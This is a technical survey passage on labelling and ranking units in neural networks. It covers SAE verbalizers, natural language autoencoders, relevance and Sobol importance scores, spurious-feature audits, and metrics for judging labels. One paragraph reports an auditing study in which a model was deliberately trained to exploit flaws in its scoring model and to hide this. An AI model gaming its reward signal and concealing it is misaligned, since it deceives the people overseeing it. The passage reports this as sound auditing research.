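All of these procedures inherit the weaknesses of the examples they start from. Describing what a unit does to the output can reduce this dependence. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, such labels were better than example-based ones at predicting a unit's effects but worse at predicting its inputs, so someone given only one label needs to know whether it describes the unit's inputs or its effects.

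SAEVerbalizer, which Meng and colleagues published in August 2026, generates a label directly from an SAE feature's direction in the model's activation space. It adds this direction to the model's activations while the model processes a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and uses the model's continuation as the label.

For the activations $h_s$ at the last few tokens of the prompt, the change is

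$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. It is the only information about the feature that the model receives.

Without training for this task, an ordinary model wrote a label that matched the existing one for only 1–3% of features. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers above the injection point on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and labels. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of example-based labels.

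Many of those labels were poor. Even among the 45 features whose examples had looked coherent in the hand check, only 23 had accurate labels. Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter out unsuitable pairs before training.

To measure success, another language model judged whether each new label matched the one in the database. For the largest verbalizer, a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on features from layer 16, agreement was 52–56% on features drawn from the whole SAE and 80.5% on features near the start of the SAE's list, which the SAE's training prioritizes. With only 1,500 training pairs, these figures were already 36–41% and 74%. In a late layer, agreement on features from the whole SAE was only about 25%, perhaps because few layers remain there to turn the direction into words.

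The trained verbalizer also worked on a second SAE for the same layer, with 57–66% agreement. Its main practical advantage is that labelling another SAE for that layer no longer requires searching a large body of text.

These numbers don't show that the new labels are better than labels based on examples. A perfect copy of the database would score 100%, and a correction to a wrong label would count as an error. The judge also accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the reference or strongly associated with it, so "sport" could match "tennis serve". The test covered only features whose examples and labels had passed the filter, which are probably the easiest ones.

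The best evidence that the verbalizer's labels improve on the database's is a handful of selected cases. One feature peaks on the word "forever" in many contexts. The database labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer wrote "forever". Another feature responds to words that start with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci". The database labels it "Gu followed by letters or syllables", while the verbalizer wrote "gu- prefix". The verbalizer's labels are shorter and more exact, but Meng and colleagues present them as examples, not as a measured gain.

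Every training pair has a label, so the verbalizer isn't trained to decline. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction of a feature for "lessons learned", the verbalizer wrote "lesson plan". An SAE feature is never active in reverse, so this label describes a direction that the SAE doesn't use. A fluent label is therefore not evidence that the feature has a clear concept. People still need to compare the label with a few real activations, so some of the work with examples remains.

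### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to turn all of a layer's activations at one token into a few short paragraphs of English. The text describes what the model represents at that token, rather than giving an individual neuron or feature a permanent label.

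An NLA consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbalizer turns the activations *h* into a text. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the researchers judge explanations this way because nobody can check directly what an activation encodes.

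The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7.

The two models could reconstruct accurately by developing a private code that people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first train the verbalizer to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, and later penalize it for drifting too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the verbalizer's texts or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code.

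For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and in one conversation before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers. With a search for top examples, someone would have had to pick the right unit first.

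An auditing test comes closest to comparing NLAs with labelled SAE features. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find out why the trained model behaved as it did. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that links them.

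This result is impressive, but it compares two complete tools rather than two ways of labelling. The researchers trained both tools on general text, and earlier work had shown that SAEs trained without the relevant documents don't learn a clear feature for this idea. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on those documents. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, and NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring model.

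### Identifying an activation or explaining it

NLA texts often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the texts became more informative. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the texts for themes and use other methods to check what they find.

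A reader can check a claim about the input by looking at the input, but claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld raise an objection about this second kind of claim in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). They argue that a good reconstruction shows that a text picks out the right activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

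Their example is a text that states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't change the score, and replacing it with a false claim would matter only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from the original.

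Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some contrary evidence. Deleting true claims from the texts hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy and concerned only claims about the input. False claims related to the input also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rises with closeness to the right topic, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest.

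Their argument seems right about the score, but they ran no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the claims about a model's purposes are wrong. The argument also applies to ordinary labels. As they note, Bills and colleagues had already pointed out that a label can predict a neuron's activations by naming something that merely occurs alongside the real concept.

The original researchers used other evidence besides reconstruction. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the NLA text suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

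Šekrst and Geld want to make this kind of test routine. They suggest listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. A researcher would then edit a claim about what the activation does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

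Other papers try to reduce the false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains the verbalizer with a reconstructor that models the whole range of activations compatible with a text instead of a single best guess. In three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduces false claims, and lets the verbalizer read several layers and positions at once. It reports that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, so a higher FVE doesn't always mean a more useful text.

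An NLA is probably most useful to an annotator labelling units as a second opinion on a reference example. If a feature peaks on "she" in a sentence about Marie Curie, the NLA text for that token might mention Curie, a scientist or only a woman. The text covers everything the layer represents at that token, so the annotator still has to work out which part belongs to the feature.

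## Ranking concepts and deciding which to label first

Models can now generate thousands of labels, but people still have to check them. Most investigators therefore sort the units by importance and work down from the top, so what they find depends on how they define importance.

### Four meanings of "important"

A unit can be important to:

- one prediction, if it contributed a large share of the output for a given image or text;
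- a class, if it contributes a lot across many images of, say, safes;
- the model overall, if many outputs depend on it;
- the investigator's question, if the answer would change depending on what the unit responds to.

A unit's effect on the model's output can differ from its relevance to the user's question. A channel that responds to rulers may have little effect on a skin classifier's output for most images, but a hospital that wants to know whether the classifier relies on accidental cues should examine that channel early.

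For a single prediction, Achtibat and colleagues use the same sum over a channel's positions that ranks images in relevance maximization:

$$R(x \mid \theta) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

As before, θ includes the output being explained. A channel with relevances of 3, 1, 0 and −1 at its four positions has a total of 3, which is a 15% share of a class score of 20.

Ranking units for a class means combining these totals over many images, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose two units have these shares in 100 images of the same class:

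| Unit | Share of relevance | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% in every image | 6% | 6% |
| B | 80% in 5 images, 0% in the other 95 | 4% | 80% |

The mean ranks A first, while the maximum ranks B first. The maximum is good at finding units that matter a lot in only a few images. However, a single odd image can determine a unit's maximum, and the maximum tends to rise as the dataset grows. If the dataset is large, a reasonable compromise is to average over the 1% of images in which the unit is most relevant.

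Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out in a mean. A unit that adds 10% in half of the images and subtracts 10% in the rest has a mean of zero, although it affects every prediction. Averaging the absolute values avoids this but hides whether the unit counts for or against the class, so it makes sense to report both averages.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits a concept's importance to a class into prevalence and reliability. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round, yellow objects came first much less often, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly.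 It makes sense to label the peel first to learn how the network usually recognizes lemons, or the pile first to look for weak spots. Prevalence shouldn't be the only criterion, because a concept that always comes second has a prevalence of zero.

Importance to the model overall is the hardest of these to measure fairly, because it depends on the mix of images in the probing dataset. If half the images show dogs, units for dogs will rank at the top.

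### Relevance, ablation and variance

Ablation means switching a unit off and measuring how far the output falls. This gives more direct evidence of what the network needs than relevance does, but it can miss units that can substitute for each other.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use a score based on variance. CRAFT takes crops of the images that a network assigns to one class and approximates their activations *A* with a few directions:

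$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The columns of *W* are the directions, which serve as the units here, and *U* records how much of each direction every crop contains. Neither matrix can contain negative numbers. For "chain saw", the directions seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

A direction can be useful for describing the activations without mattering to the prediction. Grass may help to describe a photograph of a St Bernard, for example, even if the network would recognize the dog without it. CRAFT therefore multiplies the amount of each concept *i* by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the output *Y*. After many repetitions, it calculates the total Sobol index:

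$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The numerator is how much the output varies with concept *i* when every other concept is held fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. The index therefore includes effects that concept *i* has only in combination with other concepts.

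Two equally active units are enough to show how the three scores differ. Let both have an activation of 1, and let the output be their sum, their product or their maximum:

| Output | Share of relevance, each | Drop when one is switched off | Total Sobol index, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Product (the output needs both) | 50% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Maximum (either is enough) | 50% | 0% | 0.60 |

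Each unit's relevance is always 50%, because any rule that conserves relevance and treats the two units alike has to split it evenly. Ablation distinguishes the three cases, but in the last one it would put both units at the bottom of the list, although switching off both would remove the whole output. The Sobol index keeps them near the top. But with the product and the maximum, the two units' indices add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of a whole.

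The Sobol index also does not show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. If the output is a simple sum, each unit's index is proportional to the square of its contribution, so a unit that adds 15 points gets the same index as one that subtracts 15.

In tests on more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed or added CRAFT's concepts in order of importance and recorded the class score. The score changed faster when they ranked the concepts with Sobol indices than with TCAV, which relies on gradients. They argue that gradients get noisier the further a layer is from the output. *FACE* (2025) still prefers Sobol indices to TCAV because of these results. But the tests did not compare Sobol indices with relevance propagation or with switching off one concept at a time.

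Fel and colleagues (2023) proved that, in the penultimate layer, four methods rank concepts in the best possible order for three standard faithfulness tests. The four include integrated gradients and switching off one concept at a time. This is because the class score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. The Sobol index can't guarantee the best order, because it would rank a concept with a strong negative contribution among the first to remove. In earlier layers of a ResNet-50, where the proof doesn't apply, importance scores were generally less faithful.

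For the penultimate layer, activation times weight is enough to rank units. For earlier layers, relevance is a practical way to make a shortlist, since one backward pass scores every unit for an image, while ablation takes a separate run for each unit. The investigator can then switch off the shortlisted units, singly and in groups, to find any that compensate for one another.

### A labelling budget

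Suppose eight units carry all the relevance for a class. If their contributions are additive, we can calculate each unit's share of the variance by dividing its squared contribution by the sum of all eight squared contributions.

| Unit | Share of relevance | Covered so far | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 52% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 67% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 10% | 77% | 5.4% |
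| 5 | 8% | 85% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 6% | 91% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 5% | 96% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 4% | 100% | 0.9% |

At five minutes per unit, naming three of the eight units takes 15 minutes and covers 67% of the relevance. Naming the other five takes another 25 minutes and covers the remaining 33%. Stopping after three or four seems sensible.

Measured by variance, the same three names cover 87%. The network and labels are the same, so a claim to have "explained 87% of the model" means little without the measure. If some units have negative relevance, the calculation also needs absolute values, or the shares of the positive units can add up to more than 100%.

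Now suppose this is a skin classifier and unit 8 responds to rulers, which doctors sometimes place next to a mole to show its size. Rulers appear in 5% of the images, and in those images the unit carries 80% of the relevance. Its mean relevance is 0.05 × 80% = 4%, so it ranks last. An investigator who stops after three labels will never see it. For the images with rulers, those three labels cover at most 20% of the relevance, even though they cover 67% on average. If rulers appeared in only 1% of the images, the unit's mean would be 0.8%, and it probably wouldn't be on the list.

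One remedy is to reserve some labels for units that ranking by the mean would miss. With ten labels, one could label the six units with the highest means, the three with the highest maxima and one picked at random, as a small check on what the list leaves out. It can also help to rank the units again using only misclassified images, or to run a text search for known hazards such as rulers.

To examine a VGG-16 trained to detect melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues took each neuron's highest relevance for "melanoma" and for "other" over the test images. Neurons for reddish skin and blue plasters were highly relevant to "other", and neurons for measuring scales were slightly more relevant to "melanoma".

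They then switched off 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, all labelled as responding to accidental cues. Accuracy rose slightly on clean images but still fell by over 20% when the researchers added a red tint to images without melanoma. Retraining the network on images with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints worked much better. Evidently the 40 labelled neurons didn't account for all of the network's response to red skin. Many weakly relevant units can jointly represent a concept, and no ranking of single units will put that concept at the top.

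### Other sorting rules

Sorting by mean activation takes the least compute, but it ranks units too highly if they are always somewhat active or happen to produce large values, even when later layers hardly use them.

A different approach is to look for units whose activations are usually low and occasionally very high. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median and labels only neurons whose ratio exceeds a threshold. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 4 and a median of 0.2 has a ratio of 20, while one with values of 3 and 1.5 has a ratio of 2 and probably responds to many different kinds of input.

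They argue that describing a neuron without a well-defined function does harm, because readers will take noise for meaning. That seems right, but a peaked distribution shows only that a unit is selective, not that the output depends on it. The ratio also fails for very rare concepts. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the images and outputs zero on the rest, its 99th percentile and its median are both zero. Many SAE features are at least this rare. Labels from the complete method activated their neurons about 1.5 times as often as labels from the best earlier method. But the method also tests labels and discards the bad ones, so this result doesn't show how much the sorting helped.

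Researchers can also start with the units whose examples are easiest to understand. This quickly produces many good labels, which is useful for a demonstration or for training a labelling model. It is a risky way to inspect a network, because it postpones the confusing units indefinitely. Bouanani and colleagues note that only about 20% of neurons were explainable individually by FALCON's criteria, so this rule could leave most of a layer unexamined.

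*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes earlier work that looked for features associated with a model's mistakes. Ranking concepts this way misses accidental cues that the network uses when it gets the answer right, because those cues aren't associated with any mistakes.

The most promising way to find surprises is to start with units that have high relevance but no automatic label. These units affect the output but match nothing on the list of expected concepts, so they need more attention than the others. This rule assumes that the automatic labels are right, so it would miss a watermark detector labelled "white strokes".

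### Measuring clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

To sort units by how clear their examples are, one needs a number for clarity. SemanticLens calculates it from the embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of a unit's cropped examples, using the average cosine similarity *s* over all pairs:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} s(v_i, v_j)$$

For polysemanticity, a standard clustering method divides the examples into two groups. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ as the sums of the embeddings in each group, the measure is

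$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - s(c_1, c_2)$$

Suppose that pictures of the same thing have identical embeddings and pictures of different things have perpendicular ones. Four examples then give these scores:

| Examples | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Four cats | 1 | 0 |
| Two cats and two cars | 0.33 | 1 |
| A cat, a car, a harp and a cloud | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same polysemanticity, but the unit in the second row needs two labels, while the one in the third may not warrant any. Calculating the clarity of each group separately would distinguish the two units. Clarity is 1 for both the cats and the cars, but 0 for a group containing a cat and a harp.

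Redundancy describes a set of *m* units. Each unit has an average embedding $\vartheta_k$, and the measure takes each unit's similarity to its closest neighbour and averages the results:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k} \max_{j \ne k} s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

If units A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C of 0.2, and B and C of 0.3, the similarities of A, B and C to their closest neighbours are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The redundancy is the mean of these, 0.7.

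Dreyer and colleagues compared the scores for clarity, polysemanticity and similarity between two units against the judgements of more than 200 crowd workers, and found correlations above 0.74. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three concepts, the measures often did better than the participants, though the researchers note that crowd workers have an incentive to work quickly.

The scores agree fairly well with what people see in the examples, but they don't show whether the examples represent the unit well or whether the unit has a role of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for random directions in BERT also shared clear themes. A low clarity score doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless, because examples of an abstract concept can look very different from one another.

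These measures are more useful for dividing up the work than for deciding what to ignore. A labelling model can name relevant units with high clarity, with a quick check by a person, while relevant units with low clarity need more examples, better crops or an expert. High redundancy suggests that one name may fit several units. Redundancy was higher in wide networks such as ResNet-101, and it rose in a VGG-13 when the researchers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

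### Giving one name to several units

Labelling similar units as a group saves time and can change the ranking. The ResNet-50 that Dreyer and colleagues studied, for example, has many dog neurons that could be labelled together. If twenty units for fur each have 2% of the relevance, none would make the top three in the budget above, but together they have 40%.

One way to find groups is to compare the embeddings of the units' examples. Achtibat and colleagues compare activations instead. For channels *q* and *p*, they take *q*'s reference images, calculate the cosine similarity between the two channels' grids of activations on each image, and average the results to get $\cos_{qp}$. They repeat this with *p*'s images and average the two numbers:

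$$\rho_{qp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos_{qp} + \cos_{pq}\right)$$

The result is close to 1 if the channels respond in the same places. In layer "features.40" of a VGG-16, this method placed several channels near filter 446. Their examples showed typewriter and laptop keys, round buttons on telephones and remote controls, and, more surprisingly, roof shingles photographed at an angle. An annotator might reasonably label the whole group "buttons" or "small tiles".

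The group includes the four button filters that are active in partly the same places on a remote control, so they are a good test of whether one name is enough. The heatmaps showed that filters 7 and 94 (round buttons) count for "remote control" and against "laptop", while filter 357 (keyboards) does the reverse. Filter 446 matters little for either class but is highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

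The name "buttons" is correct for all four and would be enough to find every unit that reacts to buttons, but it doesn't explain how the network distinguishes a remote control from a laptop. Adding up the group's relevance hides the difference further, because opposing contributions cancel. If the round-button filters contribute +5 to "remote control" and filter 357 contributes −4, the total is +1, which suggests that buttons hardly matter.

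Dreyer and colleagues make the same point about their redundancy measure. The stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish have similar meanings, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

It helps to compare what two units do for each class before merging them. Suppose one filter has an average relevance of +4 for "remote control" and −3 for "laptop", and another has −3 and +4. The cosine similarity of these two lists is −24/25, or −0.96, so the filters have almost opposite uses, even if their activations are similar. Two-level names such as "buttons: round" and "buttons: keyboard" keep the filters grouped while showing how they differ.

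### What the network uses to recognize an ox

Dreyer and colleagues combined several of these ideas in an audit of how a ResNet-50 recognizes the class "Ox". They labelled the neurons automatically and used relevance to find the ones that matter for the class. Some relevant neurons matched expected concepts, such as horns, while others got no label.

The researchers inspected these unlabelled neurons by hand and found ones for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. All three were spurious concepts, meaning they tend to appear with the object but aren't part of it. The training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen, palm trees in the background and watermarks over the picture. The same neurons also mattered for other classes, such as "thatch" and "swimming trunks" for the palm-tree neuron, and "safe" and "bulletproof vest" for the watermark neuron.

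The next step was to list valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the known spurious ones. Each neuron in the penultimate layer got two scores, its highest similarity to any valid concept and its highest similarity to any spurious one, with the similarity to the empty template subtracted from both. Neurons for palm trees, Indian people and carts were also relevant in that layer.

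High relevance on real photographs doesn't show that these concepts are enough to produce the answer "Ox", so the researchers generated pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox. When a picture contained a single concept, the probability that its "Ox" score was lower than that of a random real photograph of an ox was above 98%. With an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, this fell to 91%, and "Ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the pictures. No single cue was decisive, but the combination had a stronger effect. It was sensible to test the cues as a group, because someone auditing single units could have dismissed each one as harmless.

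Dreyer and colleagues extended the comparison with valid concepts to 26 more ImageNet classes. In every class, some of the relevant neurons responded to spurious or background concepts, including snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". The last could lead to unfair treatment, since the network is using a person's appearance to identify an object.

The "every class" result is less alarming than it sounds, because the audit used each neuron's highest relevance on any test image, so one unusual photograph could be enough to make a neuron count. A concept could also fail to match because the list of valid concepts was incomplete. The individual findings are solid enough to act on, but they don't show how often the network depends on such cues.

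### Asking crowd workers about the top five

Singla and Feizi asked people a simpler question. Crowd workers didn't have to name a feature, only to decide whether it was part of the object. The researchers used the 2,048 features in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network resist small, deliberate changes to its input and tends to make its features easier to recognize. They scored feature *j* for class *i* as

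$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from the feature to the class score. This is the mean contribution, so for this layer it is well founded. They kept the five highest-scoring features for each of 232 classes, including those that several models had found easiest and hardest.

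Workers saw the five images that most activated a feature, out of those assigned to the class, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to amplify the feature. They also saw a definition of the class and three photographs of it. They then said whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or background. Five people judged each case. The feature was core if most of them chose "part of the main object" and spurious if most chose one of the other two answers.

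Of the 1,160 features judged, 160 were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. All five features judged for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" were spurious.

Because the ranking came from a different network, the researchers then had to test whether an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on the same things. They did this by adding noise to the regions that the features highlight. For "drake", a male duck, the network's normal accuracy was 95.4%. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6%.

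*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the judgements to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, five for each class, 4,370 were core and 630 were spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers labelled 3,840 new pairs for the extension, completing about 140 tasks each at $0.10 per task. The total pay was roughly $1,900, or 50 cents per pair for five judgements. At the average wage of $8 an hour, each judgement took about 45 seconds. The cost was low for an audit of 768 classes because the ranking had already reduced the features to label from 2,048 per class to five.

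The short list is also the main weakness, because it can miss spurious features. In the original study, every rank from first to fifth contained at least 19 spurious features, and ranks four and five contained more than the higher ranks. Singla and Feizi conclude that a thorough search may need more than five features per class. A core feature is more likely to rank at the top because the object is in almost every image, whereas a spurious cue may be in only some. The ruler in the skin example ranks low for the same reason.

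Heatmaps also can't show a property that has no specific location in the image. The researchers warn that the method may miss cues such as a person's gender or race.

Each judgement of "core" or "spurious" applies to a pair of one feature and one class. Singla and colleagues show one feature, probably for mountains, that is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot". The feature can keep the same name for all of these classes, so 5,000 judgements require at most 2,048 names. Someone who wants to switch the feature off because it is spurious for "alpine ibex" first has to check how that affects predictions of "volcano".

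## Testing whether a label is right

The label "dog" can make three different claims about a unit:

- the reference examples show dogs;
- the unit activates on inputs that contain dogs and not on others;
- the unit affects the output in a way that has to do with dogs, for instance by raising the scores of dog breeds.

An annotator who labels a unit from a grid of dog photographs has checked only that the label fits those photographs. Separate tests must show whether the label predicts the unit's activations on other inputs and whether it describes the unit's effect on the output.

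### A label that fits every example

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 images, and 200 of them show dogs. A unit fires on only 50 images, all of which show dogs.

| | Dog | No dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 50 | 0 |
| Unit doesn't fire | 150 | 800 |

The label "dog" fits all of the top 50 examples an annotator would see, but the unit is inactive on three quarters of the dog images. The real concept may be narrower, such as a dog with its tongue out.

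If we treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires, two standard measures describe its errors. Recall is how often the concept is present when the unit fires, here 50 out of 50 times, or 100%. Precision is how often the unit fires when the concept is present, here 50 out of 200 times, or 25%.

Correlation takes both kinds of error into account. Let $a_i$ be the unit's activation on input *i*, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the input contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. With means μ and standard deviations σ over *n* inputs, the correlation is

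$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

For "dog", counting each activation as 1 or 0, the result is about 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect label.

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the prediction is right, is misleading here because the unit is usually inactive. The label "dog" gives the right prediction for 850 of the 1,000 images. But if the dataset had no volcanoes, "volcano" would give the right prediction for 950, because it would predict that the unit is inactive on every image.

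In many user studies, people see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label matches them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so for a unit that responds specifically to dogs, the label "animal" would score as well as "dog".

### Testing the measures themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two simple tests to 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to score labels. Both tests start with a correct label. The missing labels test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra labels test adds the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too general. A sensible measure should give a lower score in both cases.

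Here is what happens to a perfect label for a unit that fires on 50 of 1,000 images:

| Images that the label covers | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 of the right 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The right 50 and 50 others | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Recall doesn't count the extra images, and precision doesn't count the missing ones. Both errors lower accuracy, but only a little, and the drop is smaller for units that fire more rarely. For a unit that fires on one input in 10,000, doubling the label's coverage lowers accuracy by 0.0001. This matters for SAE features, many of which fire about that rarely.

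The researchers ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds).

They also used units whose concept is already known, such as the output neuron for a particular class, and checked whether each measure gave correct labels higher scores than incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88 and recall 0.67, on a scale where random guessing is near 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. Cosine similarity came close to correlation, but it is harder to recommend because it is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

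Correlation works this well only if the inputs are a fair sample. To save effort, Bills and colleagues tested labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, and others copied this method. With such a mixture, correlation fails the extra labels test and drops to 0.66 in the test with known concepts.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still tests labels this way, using 10 top examples and 15 random ones for features of crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs. A language model judged which texts matched each label, and its average accuracy was at least 88% on both active and inactive texts.

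Such a score is weak evidence. If the 50 firing images and the 150 other dogs were in a dataset of 100,000 images instead of 1,000, only about 2% of random samples of fifteen images would include a dog that doesn't activate the unit. "Dog" would therefore get a perfect score in nearly all tests, although its precision would still be 25%.

### Asking a crowd at a reasonable price

Measuring correlation properly is expensive because someone has to check every image in the dataset for the concept, even though most of the images have nothing to do with the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that testing a single label with three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600. They found two ways to reduce the cost.

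The obvious economy is to rate a random sample, but most concepts are too rare for that. If a concept appears in 0.2% of the images, a random sample of 90 has no example of it about 84% of the time. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which favours the images that affect the correlation most. These include images with a high activation that probably contain the concept. Nobody has rated the images yet, so SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, supplies a rough guess. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar s_i$ as the standardized activation and SigLIP rating, the probability of drawing image *i* is

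$$q_i \propto \left|\bar a_i\, \bar s_i + \epsilon\right|$$

The small constant ε gives every image some chance of being drawn. An image ten times as likely to be drawn as in a plain random sample counts only a tenth as much, so the favoured images don't distort the average. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. If SigLIP doesn't suit the domain, the researchers suggest sampling by squared activation, which also helped a lot.

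Raters also make mistakes. For five neurons with obvious concepts, such as lizards, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

Majority voting ignores how rare the concept is, and Bayes' rule can take it into account. Let π be the probability, before anyone rates the image, that it contains the concept. If α of *m* raters say yes and each is wrong with probability η, then

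$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{\pi (1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\pi (1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

If two raters both say yes, a starting probability π of 1% rises only to 31%, while a starting probability of 50% from SigLIP rises to 98%. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the probability stays at π. Starting from SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

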